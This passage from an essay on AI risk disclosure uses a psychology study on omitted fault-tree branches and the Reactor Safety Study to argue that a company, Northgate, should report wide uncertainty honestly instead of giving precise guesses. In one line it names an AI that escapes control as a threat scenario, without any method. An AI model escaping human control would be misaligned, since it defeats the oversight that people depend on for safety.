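Experimental evidence suggests that a list of dangers can make people forget what is missing from it. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was to blame. Others saw the same diagram without several of its main branches. They should have assigned almost half of the failures to "all other problems" to make up for the missing branches, but assigned only about 14%. If Northgate had considered only an AI that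 escapes control and forgotten about terrorists using one to design a virus, most readers probably wouldn't notice either.

The Reactor Safety Study also looked more reliable than it was, and its reviewers wanted to keep the analysis but be more honest about its limits. The same approach seems right for AI, which is partly why the disclosure has entries on dissent, outside checks and unknowns. An outside reviewer is more likely than an ordinary reader to notice a missing branch in the analysis, but she must be able to publish her objections without the company's permission.

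But no format can turn a guess into an analysis. If Northgate's staff have no reason to choose 34% over 15%, the company should leave out the two theories and state that its staff's guesses run from 0.5% to 60% and that it knows of no test that would narrow that range. Most of the other entries would then be "not known". This disclosure would be better than the specimen despite having fewer numbers, and a reader might refuse consent because of it.
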